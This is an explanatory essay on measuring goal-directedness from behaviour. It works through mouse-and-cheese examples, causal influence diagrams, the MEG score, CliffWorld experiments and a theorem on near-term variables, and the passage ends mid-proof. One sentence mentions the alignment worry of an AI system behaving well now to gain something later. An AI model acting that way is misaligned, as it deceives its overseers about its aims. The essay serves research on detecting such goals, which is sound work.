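# Testing whether an agent is goal-directed toward distant outcomes from its near-term behaviour

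## The question and the tools it needs

*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, describes goal-directedness as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". The outcome an agent steers toward may be seconds or years away. An observer watches the agent only for a limited time, the observation window, but may want to know whether it is steering toward something that will happen long after the window ends. This question arises for animals and people as well as machines, but much of the recent formal work on it comes from AI research, where many worries about harm concern systems that pursue goals.

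A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese lies in the left or the right square, with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which. The mouse moves one square and gets the cheese, and the observer stops watching. The mouse may want to eat the cheese now, or it may be adding to its reserves for the winter. It would make the same move in either case. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a mouse like this, without the winter, as their running example. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether such a mouse aims to eat the cheese right away or to claim it now and eat it later. They also ask whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later, a question that already has the form of a test.

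Three questions need to be kept separate here. The first is whether the mouse can affect its winter reserves at all. If the cheese will rot within days whatever the mouse does, no move inside the window can change its reserves in January, so those reserves cannot help explain the move. MacDermott and colleagues require of their measure that a system not count as goal-directed toward something it has no power to affect. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. Because the stone cannot move, its staying put is no evidence for or against a craving for cheese, and an observer should not confuse lacking a goal with lacking the means to reach it.

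However, influencing an outcome is not enough to show that the mouse has a goal about it. The mouse's move also affects how the square smells afterwards and whether a second mouse goes hungry, and few people would say that the mouse is aiming for either. So the observer must also ask whether a goal about the winter predicts what the mouse does. A mouse that heads for the cheese eight times in ten fits the winter goal better than one that wanders at random, but it fits the goal of eating now just as well.

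Predicting the mouse's behaviour well doesn't settle whether it wants the reserves for their own sake. A goal is terminal if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it for what it leads to. In *True Believers*, a paper in the philosophy of mind, Dennett (1981) draws the line where the question "Why?" stops. People need no further motive for wanting comfort or survival, but they want many other things as means to ends they already have. For a mouse that simply likes eating, the cheese is close to terminal and a fuller store in January is a side effect. For the provident mouse, the cheese is instrumental. A distant goal can be instrumental too, since this mouse may want the fuller store only to live until spring.

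### The mouse as a decision problem

Four variables are enough to state the case exactly. C is the side the cheese is on, and D is the mouse's decision, left or right. N, the near variable, is whether the mouse has the cheese when the window closes. F, the distant outcome, is whether the mouse has enough food in mid-winter.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps an agent's information to its choices. One policy for the mouse is to move toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side the cheese is on. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. If the mouse cares about cheese now, the function might give +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The policy's expected utility (the probability-weighted average) is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

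Now suppose that the mouse cares only about having enough food for the winter, with utility 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and that the cheese raises its chance of having enough from 0.3 to 0.7. These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on them. The same policy has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and always moving toward the cheese would raise it to 0.7. Going to the cheese every time is the best policy under either utility function, so seeing the mouse do this cannot show which one it has.

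For longer sequences of choices, researchers often use a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, makes a decision and receives a reward. The next state depends on the current state and decision, and possibly on chance, but not on anything earlier. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the decision and the reward at each step depend only on the state at that step, and the utility function is the sum of the rewards. A state for the autumn mouse would have to include its square, the side of the cheese, the date and the size of its store. If the state left out the store, the mouse's earlier foraging would affect January in a way that the state did not capture, which the definition forbids. An observation window of one move covers a single decision in a process that lasts for months. If the mouse can smell the direction of the cheese but does not know the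 full state, the process is partially observable.

A causal graph represents the situation as variables joined by arrows from causes to their direct effects, without loops. The mouse's graph has four arrows:

C → D, C → N, D → N, N → F

The cheese's side affects where the mouse goes. The side and the move together settle whether it gets the cheese, and having the cheese affects the winter. Each variable needs a probability distribution given only its direct causes, and the probability of any complete course of events is the product of these:

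P(c, d, n, f) = P(c) × P(d | c) × P(n | c, d) × P(f | n)

The factor P(d | c) is the mouse's policy.

A causal influence diagram adds a hypothesis about which variables are choices and what the choices are for. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, sort the variables into decision nodes, utility nodes (numbers that the agent tries to make large) and chance nodes (everything else). The diagram comes with probabilities for every variable except the decisions, and a policy supplies the probabilities for the decisions. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls arrows into a decision "information links" because they show what the agent knows when it decides. For the mouse, C is a chance node, D is a decision node, and C → D is an information link.

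*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a diagram for a similar mouse on an icy floor. An arrow runs from the mouse's decision to go left or right to its new position, which may be the wrong one because the mouse can slip, and another runs from the position to a utility node for getting the cheese. The autumn mouse can be diagrammed in two ways, with the arrow into the utility node coming from either N, the cheese in hand, or F, the winter reserves. Both diagrams have the same chance nodes and information link, and the observer has to find out which one places the utility node correctly.

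### Reading independence from the graph

Much of the test depends on knowing when one variable carries information about another. D-separation is a rule for working this out from the arrows alone. To apply it, we trace each route between two variables, following arrows in either direction, and examine every run of three neighbouring variables along it. Conditioning on a variable means taking its value as known, and the effect depends on how the arrows connect the three variables.

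- In a chain, A → B → C, the route is open until the observer knows B. The mouse's move is informative about the winter, but once the observer knows whether the mouse got the cheese, the move adds nothing along this route.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the route is also open until the observer knows B. A cold autumn thickens the mouse's fur and thins the seed crop, so thick fur is a sign of scarce seeds, but only to someone who does not know how cold the autumn was.
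- In a collider, A → B ← C, the route is closed until the observer learns B or some later effect of B. Everitt and colleagues use a burglar alarm that a small earthquake can also set off. Burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other, but after the alarm has sounded, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

A route is open only if every run of three consecutive variables along it is open. Two sets of variables are d-separated by a third set if knowing the third leaves no open route between them. The two sets are then independent given the third, whatever the probabilities in the graph. If a route remains open, the two sets are dependent for some choices of probabilities but may be independent for others.

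In the mouse's graph, two paths connect the move D with the winter F: D → N → F and, through the cheese C, D ← C → N → F. N is the middle of a chain on both paths, so conditioning on N blocks them and screens off F from D. The 2024 theorem at the centre of the test assumes a separation of this kind.

Knowing N also opens a route between the move and the side of the cheese, because N is a collider between them. If the mouse has no sense of smell, the arrow C → D disappears, and its move alone is no guide to where the cheese was. But an observer who learns that the mouse went left and got the cheese can conclude that the cheese was on the left. This causes no problem if the side of the cheese affects the winter only through N. But if the cheese always falls on the side where more food will turn up in December, there is also an arrow C → F, and knowing N opens the route D → N ← C → F. The move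 then carries information about the winter even for someone who already knows whether the mouse got the cheese.

### Intervening instead of watching

Observing a variable means learning its value while its causes operate as usual, whereas intervening on it means setting its value from outside, so that those causes no longer affect it. Statisticians write do(D = left) for forcing the mouse to go left regardless of where the cheese is. This intervention removes the factor P(d | c) from the product above and sets D to "left" in the remaining factors, which are otherwise unchanged. Everitt and colleagues give the general rule that an intervention affects the variable's descendants in the graph but not its ancestors.

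If the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, someone who sees it go left should believe with probability 0.8 that the cheese is on the left and the mouse will get it. But someone who carries the mouse to the left without looking learns nothing about where the cheese is, and the mouse gets it with probability 0.5.

An experimenter can also change how a variable responds to its causes, or how often it takes each value, and then see what the agent does. In *Discovering Agents*, the paper behind the post by Kenton and colleagues, the experimenter changes a probability that governs the cheese's location from 0.9 to 0.1. If the mouse is aware of the change, perhaps after repeated trials, its decision rule changes too. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

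The same kind of experiment can also help show what the mouse wants for its own sake. A mouse on ice adapts its policy to how slippery the floor is. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting, because the position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Observation alone would rarely reveal this, since in the mouse's ordinary surroundings it gets the cheese whenever it reaches the right position.

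### Ascribing a goal because it predicts

An observer who finds that some goal predicts the mouse's moves still has to justify saying that the mouse has the goal. The usual justification comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The physical stance relies on the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance requires only knowledge of the program and the assumption that it runs as designed. Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes information and goals to the machine, assumes that it is rational, and works out its best move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day had already become too complex for anyone, including their designers, to predict in practice from the physical or design stance.

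Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Everybody knows which way the mouse will go, because they ascribe beliefs and desires to it. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. According to Everitt and colleagues, an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance toward a system, and a causal graph can represent the physical stance.

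A goal is worth ascribing to a system when it helps to predict behaviour that would otherwise be hard to predict. For Dennett, there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way, and his summary of the position, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), extends it to any such system "whatever its innards". A correct prediction is not always enough to justify ascribing a goal. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as wanting above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world. The lectern does stay there, but everyone knew beforehand that it would, so ascribing the desire adds no predictive power.

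Behavioural tests use only behaviour, so they rest on Dennett's view that predictive success is itself enough to justify ascribing a goal. If having a goal depended on a particular inner mechanism, behaviour would be at most evidence of that mechanism, and two agents that behaved identically in every situation could have different goals. MacDermott and colleagues base their goal-directedness score on Dennett's view. The score measures how much better than chance a hypothesis about an agent's goal predicts its choices.

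Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure can be objective, because it expresses only how well a formal model fits the system, and the observer chooses the model. Dennett anticipated part of this objection. He argues that the observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether the stance then succeeds is a matter of fact. He accepts that two rival interpretations of someone may work about equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. By contrast, the two interpretations of the mouse seen for one move fit equally well because the observer has so little data, and watching for longer or choosing a good intervention might separate them.

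A more practical difficulty is that an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. A mouse that goes the wrong way because its nose is blocked looks like a mouse that dislikes cheese. Dennett stressed that observers have to ascribe beliefs and desires together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places the predictive measure in Dennett's tradition, but also cites a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's internal picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

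Under the intentional stance, a goal can be immediate. Dennett's mouse is an intentional system even though the cheese and safety it wants are only seconds away. Writers on AI alignment, however, commonly list "far-sighted" among the properties of a goal-directed system, along with adapting to changed circumstances and pursuing the goal efficiently. They have a practical reason to include it, because several of the dangers that concern them, such as an AI system behaving well now to gain something later, arise only if the system takes distant consequences into account.

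## Stating the hypothesis and scoring it against behaviour

One move told the observer very little, so suppose the observer now watches the mouse on twenty mornings. Each morning the cheese lies on a randomly chosen side, and the mouse smells which side and makes one move. It goes to the cheese sixteen times and away from it four times. The observer wants to know how well a goal explains this record.

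To answer, the observer has to specify four things, preferably before the first morning. The first is the decisions, which are the twenty moves and what the mouse knows when it makes each one. The second is the outcome the suspected goal concerns, such as the cheese in hand when the window closes (N) or the winter reserves (F). The third is the permitted utility functions, which are the ways of valuing that outcome that will count as goals. The fourth is the rival explanations, which the goal must explain the moves better than.

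Random choice, which gives each side a probability of 0.5, is the easiest rival hypothesis to beat. A fixed habit can be harder to beat. "Always go left" predicts the moves no better than chance here, because the cheese is on the left only half the time, but "turn toward the stronger smell" predicts them exactly as well as "wants the cheese". A suspected goal about the winter also has to be tested against the near-term goal of getting the cheese now.

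In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model moved through small grids toward a goal square, and some grids held a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of those runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led toward the key. An observer who compared only "wants to reach the square" with "moves at random" would have mistaken this habit for noise.

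### The objection that everything maximises something

The observer must restrict which utility functions count, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its twitching is optimal under a utility function that returns 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued that because not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising expected utility does not imply that a system is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument and accepts it as technically sound, but sees a closer link between goals and coherence, which a later section discusses.

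So finding a utility function that fits the mouse's behaviour is not evidence that the mouse is goal-directed. One remedy, from MacDermott and colleagues, is to let the observer define utility over a chosen set of variables that excludes the agent's own actions. If the only variable is N, whether the mouse has the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions, which prefer having the cheese, prefer not having it, or are indifferent. A function of N cannot reward a mouse for going left every morning, as a function of its actions could. Such a mouse gets the cheese half the time, as a random one would, and none of the three functions predicts its moves better than chance.

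The observer also has to leave out variables that merely duplicate the actions. If the outcome were the mouse's final square, a preference for the left square would perfectly fit the mouse that always moves left, because on a dry floor the mouse always lands on the square it moves toward.

Another remedy is to allow complicated utility functions but give them lower prior weight. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, suggest a prior weight of 2^−ℓ for each utility function, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that describes it. A function tailored to the twenty moves needs about twenty bits to list them, so its prior weight is about 2^−20. It predicts every move with certainty where chance gives one half, so the record raises its odds against chance by a factor of 2^20. The two factors cancel, leaving the tailored function no better than guessing. "Wants the cheese"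 takes the same few bits to describe for twenty moves or two thousand, so the evidence for it can outgrow the penalty for its length. The lengths depend on the programming language, but that matters less as the record gets longer.

### Comparing goals with habits

Orseau and colleagues designed their method to decide whether a system is better described as an agent or as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs without reference to a goal. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, only reacts to the board it receives, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to describe the network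 mechanically.

The test environment was a gridworld with four balloons. The permitted goals were reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, all weighted equally. A device chose its move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations, and the device could have any response in each. Averaging over all these possible responses automatically penalises devices, because a model that allows for many habits cannot predict any one of them strongly until it is updated on some data.

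The table gives each description's score in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed moves. Lower scores are better, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Observed movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
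| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent description over the device description by more than 900 to 1. The detour to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence for an agent, despite the many wasted steps, because the balloon was hard to reach and the longer record held more evidence. The system that changed its target looks like a device only because the agent description allowed a single goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional switches, the agent description's score, where lower is better, fell from 92.1 to 30.3.

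In the random case, the method gives the device a probability of 0.92. Uniform guessing among four moves would have needed 100 × log 4, or 138.6 nats, which is fewer than either description needed. The 0.92 is high only because pure chance was not among the candidates. An observer should therefore include both chance and habit as rival hypotheses.

Explanations based on habit have another advantage when the score ignores computing time. A device can imitate an agent by containing a general planning program, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computing time as well as description length, which weakens this advantage.

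### Building the score

MacDermott and colleagues score how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance alone does, and call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). We can compute MEG for the mouse using a policy that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 and the utility function from the first section, which gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The test starts with the range of expected utilities that some policy could attain. For the mouse, this range runs from −1, if it always avoids the cheese, to +1, if it always goes to the cheese. Including the whole range means that an agent can count as pursuing a goal even if it does so badly.

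The next step is to find the highest-entropy policy for each attainable expected utility. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is. For a single choice it is −Σ p log p, and for a policy it is the average of this over the situations in which the agent chooses. Many policies give the mouse an expected utility of 0.6. It could go to the cheese every time when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right, with an entropy of 0.34 nats. It could also go to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, with an entropy of 0.50 nats, the highest possible at that utility. The first policy has a bias toward the left that the goal does not explain. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, selects the second because choosing it requires no assumption beyond the level of utility.

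For a single decision, the highest-entropy policies all have the same form, known as a softmax:

π_β(d | c) = exp(β × E[U | d, c]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, c])

Here c is the side of the cheese, d is the move, β is the rationality parameter, and the sum runs over the available moves. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes the better move more reliably. With a negative β, it tends to make the worse move. With utilities of +1 and −1, the probability of going to the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Setting β = log 2 gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour.

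The last step is to see how well the best of these model mice predicts the real one. MacDermott and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual move, and subtract the logarithm that uniform guessing would give:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | C) − log ½]

For the 80% mouse, the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and log ½ is −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best-fitting β is infinite, which predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats. For a longer sequence of decisions, the score is the sum over all of them.

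Often the observer does not know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence a user's preferences in some unknown direction. The score is then the highest that any utility function in a permitted class achieves. To measure goal-directedness toward a set of variables, the observer includes every utility function over those variables in the class.

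The variables that the utility function can depend on may have to include some of what the agent observes. Suppose a trained mouse goes to the cheese when a light is green and away from it when the light is red, with each colour equally likely. The mouse scores 0 if the utility function can depend only on the cheese, but the full 0.69 if it can also depend on the light.

### What twenty mornings are worth

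The mouse's record of sixteen out of twenty matches the 80% policy exactly. Twenty choices at 0.193 nats each come to 3.86 nats, and e^3.86 is about 47. In other words, the goal model gives this record 47 times the probability that random choice gives it:

(0.8^16 × 0.2^4) / 0.5^20 ≈ 47

That figure overstates the evidence because the observer chose β after seeing the record. With β fitted afterwards, any record except a ten-ten split favours the goal model. Twelve visits to the cheese in twenty, an ordinary result for a mouse choosing at random, would favour it by 1.5 to 1.

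Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over every possible error rate instead of picking the best one. Their formula favours the goal by about 10 to 1 for sixteen mornings out of twenty, and favours chance by about 2.5 to 1 for twelve out of twenty. The observer could also fit β on the first ten mornings and score the model on the other ten. The evidence in the original record is still fairly good, since a mouse choosing at random would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 1.2% of the time.

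MacDermott and colleagues describe an average over observed sequences as an unbiased estimate of the score. This is right for a model fixed in advance, but choosing the best model after seeing the data pushes the estimate up. For a long record, fitting one parameter adds only about half a nat to the total score. A neural network with hundreds of adjustable parameters could add much more, so an observer who learns the utility function from the data has even more reason to hold out some behaviour for checking.

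### Computing the score over many moves

In a Markov decision process, a move matters for its later effects as well as its immediate reward. An algorithm called soft value iteration takes this into account by working backwards. At the last step, the value of each move is its expected reward. At every earlier step, the value is

Q_t(s, d) = E[U_t + (1/β) × log Σ_d′ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(s′, d′))]

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. The second term is a softened maximum. When β is large and positive, it is close to the value of the best next move, and when β is smaller, it also credits states that leave several good moves open. Feeding these values into the softmax formula gives the highest-entropy policy at each step, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that there is only one such policy for each attainable expected utility.

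To find the best β, the algorithm starts from a guess and computes the model agent's policy and expected utility. It raises β if the real agent has a higher expected utility than the model, and lowers β if the real agent's is lower. It then recomputes the policy and repeats until the two expected utilities are equal. For the mouse, a model with β = 0 has an expected utility of 0, while the real mouse has 0.6, so the algorithm raises β until it reaches log 2. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a second-best value. If the agent is perfectly optimal, β grows without limit while the score approaches its final value.

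When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts it and β together. If the utility function is a neural network that takes states as input, the score can have several local maxima. The algorithm may stop at one that isn't the highest, so its answer is only a lower bound on the true score.

### Properties of the score

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. The measure needs this property because the units of utility are arbitrary. MacDermott and colleagues built on an older method for inferring rewards from behaviour, which doesn't always have this property. If the observer plugs the cheese utility into the older formula, the average log-probability of a perfect mouse's moves is −0.13, but doubling the utility changes it to −0.018. MEG halves β when the utility doubles, which keeps the score the same.

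Because of this invariance, the twenty mornings of behaviour can't be used to distinguish the winter hypothesis from its near-term rival. With the first section's numbers, the mouse's chance of having enough food for the winter is 0.5 plus or minus 0.2, which is a rescaled version of the cheese utility. The winter goal therefore gets the same score of 0.19 nats, with β now about 3.5.

The score is never negative, and a mouse that moves at random gets 0. The upper limit is the sum of log(number of available moves) over all decisions, which is 13.9 nats for twenty two-way choices. An agent reaches this limit if its policy is the only optimal one. An agent can show more evidence of a goal in a larger decision problem, so raw totals from problems of different sizes are not comparable.

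If the agent cannot affect the outcome, every policy has the same expected utility. The highest-entropy policy is then the uniform one, so the score is 0.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time gets the same score for goal-directedness toward it, 0.19, as a mouse that approaches it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit. To tell the two apart, an observer can make the score negative when the agent does worse than a random one.

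An agent can do worse than random without wanting to fail. The essay *Goal-directedness* considers a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent, which might suggest that the player is trying to lose. MEG handles this case fairly well because it compares the player with one who moves at random, and even a weak player usually does better than that. MEG has more trouble with the essay's other example, a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "Wants to be in the trap" predicts the wasp's flight better than "wants to collect sugar". A wasp flying at random would probably have survived, so this one looks like a minimiser of a utility function that rewards bringing sugar home.

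The essay proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation, such as false beliefs, poor senses or a cap on how many chess positions it can examine. MEG does part of this by making the policy depend only on what the agent observes. But it represents every lack of skill with a single number, β, so a low score may reflect limited ability rather than a weak goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, the language model chose the best move less often as its grids became larger and more cluttered, although it was still instructed to reach the goal square. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a 2025 method by Everitt, Garbacea and others that first measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses those abilities.

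### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They scored each policy against this reward and then against utility functions over the states that a small neural network could learn, averaging the second set of scores over several runs.

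In the first experiment, the policies moved at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise took the best move. At ε = 0.1, the score was 2.4 nats for the known reward and 26.1 for the learned utility function. At ε = 0.5 the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at ε = 0.9 both were below 0.1. This decline is desirable, since a nearly random policy should not score as goal-directed.

The known-reward score of 2.4 is low for an agent that makes the best move at least nine times in ten. In the second experiment, an optimal agent with a single goal square scored 37.8. The gap is probably due to the kind of mistakes these agents make. A softmax agent often makes mistakes that lose little reward and rarely makes ones that lose a lot, whereas an agent that errs at random is as likely to step toward the cliff as to make a harmless detour. The softmax model can fit those steps toward the cliff only with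 a low β, which predicts the agent's good moves poorly. A learned utility function can fit the same behaviour better by reducing the penalty for the cliff. A low score can therefore result from a wrong model of the agent's errors.

The second experiment used only optimal policies but made the task progressively easier. The goal region extended for one, two, three or four squares along the top row and down the last column.

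| Length of goal region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the known reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Score for a learned utility function | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the known-reward score falls as the task becomes easier, because more policies do well and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The score falls a lot at first, but rises slightly from length 3 to length 4. The learned score stays high throughout. They explain that an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

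An observer who took the best-scoring utility function to be the agent's goal would therefore have been wrong. With a region of length 4, the agent's policy was optimal for the whole region, but a narrower goal that the policy also happened to serve scored higher. At length 1, the learned function scored lower than the known one, although the best learned function should score at least as high if the network can represent the true reward. The algorithm probably stopped at a local maximum.

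### What the observer needs to know

MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer cannot compute MEG from recorded behaviour alone. The observer must also run different policies in the agent's environment and measure the outcome, though they don't need a full causal graph. Each trial takes a morning when the outcome is the cheese, but a whole winter when it is the winter reserves, unless the observer has a trustworthy model of how autumn cheese affects the January food supply. The d-separation theorem reduces this problem because a score for near variables gives an upper bound on the score for a distant outcome.

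The computation may also be infeasible when an environment has many dimensions, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. They ran CliffWorld on a laptop, but it has only forty squares.

The choice of variables can make the score misleading in either direction. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the maximum score toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. A score can also be low because the observer left out the variable that matters. Suppose the mouse always chooses brie on one side over cheddar on the other. If N records only whether the mouse has cheese, the mouse scores 0, but if N also records the kind, it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues advise treating the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and not treating a lack of evidence as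 a lack of goals.

The score also depends on the situations the agent happened to meet. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A false goal can score well if it coincides with the true one on every observed morning. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could distinguish the two goals, but leave this to future work.

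### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue for their sceptical conclusion largely by altering the mouse example, and we can work out what MEG does in most of their cases. In one case there is no cheese, so every policy is equally good and a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. They conclude from this that the behavioural definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

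MEG gives every such mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but argue that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. However, MEG does not divide the score by its maximum, so a score of 0 means the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, even when 0 is the maximum. The same applies to their cheese-craving stone, which has only one option, so there is nothing to predict.

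In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on ending up in the hole, all policies have the same expected utility, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect that the result depends on whether the observer says that the mouse "affects" the outcome, but with this utility the score is 0 even if the observer draws an arrow from the move to the outcome. If the observer distinguishes falling in from the left from falling in from the right, the score can be positive, but for a different goal.

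Their objection about granularity is stronger. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time, and an observer needs some way to tell a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. MEG can distinguish the two when the extra condition changes the predicted behaviour, as with the narrow and wide goal regions in CliffWorld. But if two goals predict the same moves in every situation the observer has seen, as the mouse's near and distant goals do, they get the same score, and calculating it more carefully will not help.

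Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each smelling the cheese and watching the other's decision. If each decision affects the other, the graph contains a loop, and the methods for graphs without loops no longer apply. If each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment earlier, using separate variables for each moment removes the loop. An observer can also score one mouse while treating the other's policy as part of the environment, as long as the other mouse doesn't adapt. Bluffing is harder to handle because each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the known methods for solving such games need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. This limits where the score is practical, though it can still be objective where it takes too much computation to find.

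They also don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no unique internal signature, since many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about agents, because these networks only sorted data points and never acted in an environment.

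Their general charge that the observer chooses the model remains. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on a "reference frame", a set of arbitrary commitments that includes where to draw the line between the system and its environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

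That objection confuses dependence on a frame of reference with dependence on an observer's opinion. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but observers who use the same frame can agree on it and can be wrong about it. Likewise, two observers who fix the same decisions, outcome, utility functions and model of behaviour will compute the same MEG score for a given policy in a given environment. They can choose to test a goal about cheese or one about position, but that choice does not determine whether a cheese goal predicts the moves of a mouse that always goes left. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly answers that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number measures how goal-directed a mouse is in general, but their argument does not undermine the narrower claim that a goal about N predicts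 these moves better than chance by 0.19 nats per move.

They come close to accepting this near the end of the paper, where they say that the measures are not fundamentally misguided and may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They prefer to simulate many agents in a realistic environment and watch for features such as persistence, without first specifying a goal. Someone would still have to choose what the simulation records and when it stops, and a goal about the winter could still concern events after the run ends.

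## Choosing near-term variables that screen off the distant outcome

Scoring the winter goal directly is slow, because each trial of a policy lasts until January. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that lets the observer use the near variables instead. It compares the MEG scores of the decisions D toward the two sets of variables. Their paper calls the near variables S and the distant ones T. With N and F in their place, the theorem is:

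If N d-separates D from F, then MEG_F(D) ≤ MEG_N(D).

If the near-term variables N block every path between the decisions and the distant outcome F, the decisions cannot score higher for goal-directedness toward F than toward N. The score for each set of variables is the highest that any utility function over those variables achieves.

### The proof for one decision

Take any utility function over the winter, such as 1 for enough food and 0 for too little. The proof turns it into a utility function over the cheese by giving each value of N the expected winter utility that follows from it:

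U_N(n) = Σ_f P(f | n) × U_F(f)

In the earlier example, U_N is 0.7 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0.3 if it doesn't, because those are the probabilities that it has enough food.

Now consider a mouse that smells the cheese on side c and makes move d. Its expected winter utility is

E[U_F | d, c] = Σ_n P(n | d, c) × Σ_f P(f | n, d, c) × U_F(f)

Once the observer knows whether the mouse got the cheese, the smell and the move carry no further information about the winter. P(f | n, d, c) therefore equals P(f | n), the inner sum is U_N(n), and the whole expression equals E[U_N | d, c].

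The softmax formula depends on the utility function only through these expected values. At every β, a model mouse that wants winter food therefore behaves the same as one that values the cheese according to U_N, so the two goals get the same score. The same construction works for every utility function over F, so the best score toward N is at least as high as the best score toward F. It may be higher, because some preferences about N are unrelated to F.

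### The general proof

With several decisions, the value of one choice depends on what the agent does next. The proof in the paper's appendix therefore compares whole policies. It builds U_N in the same way and works out the expected utility of an arbitrary policy π:

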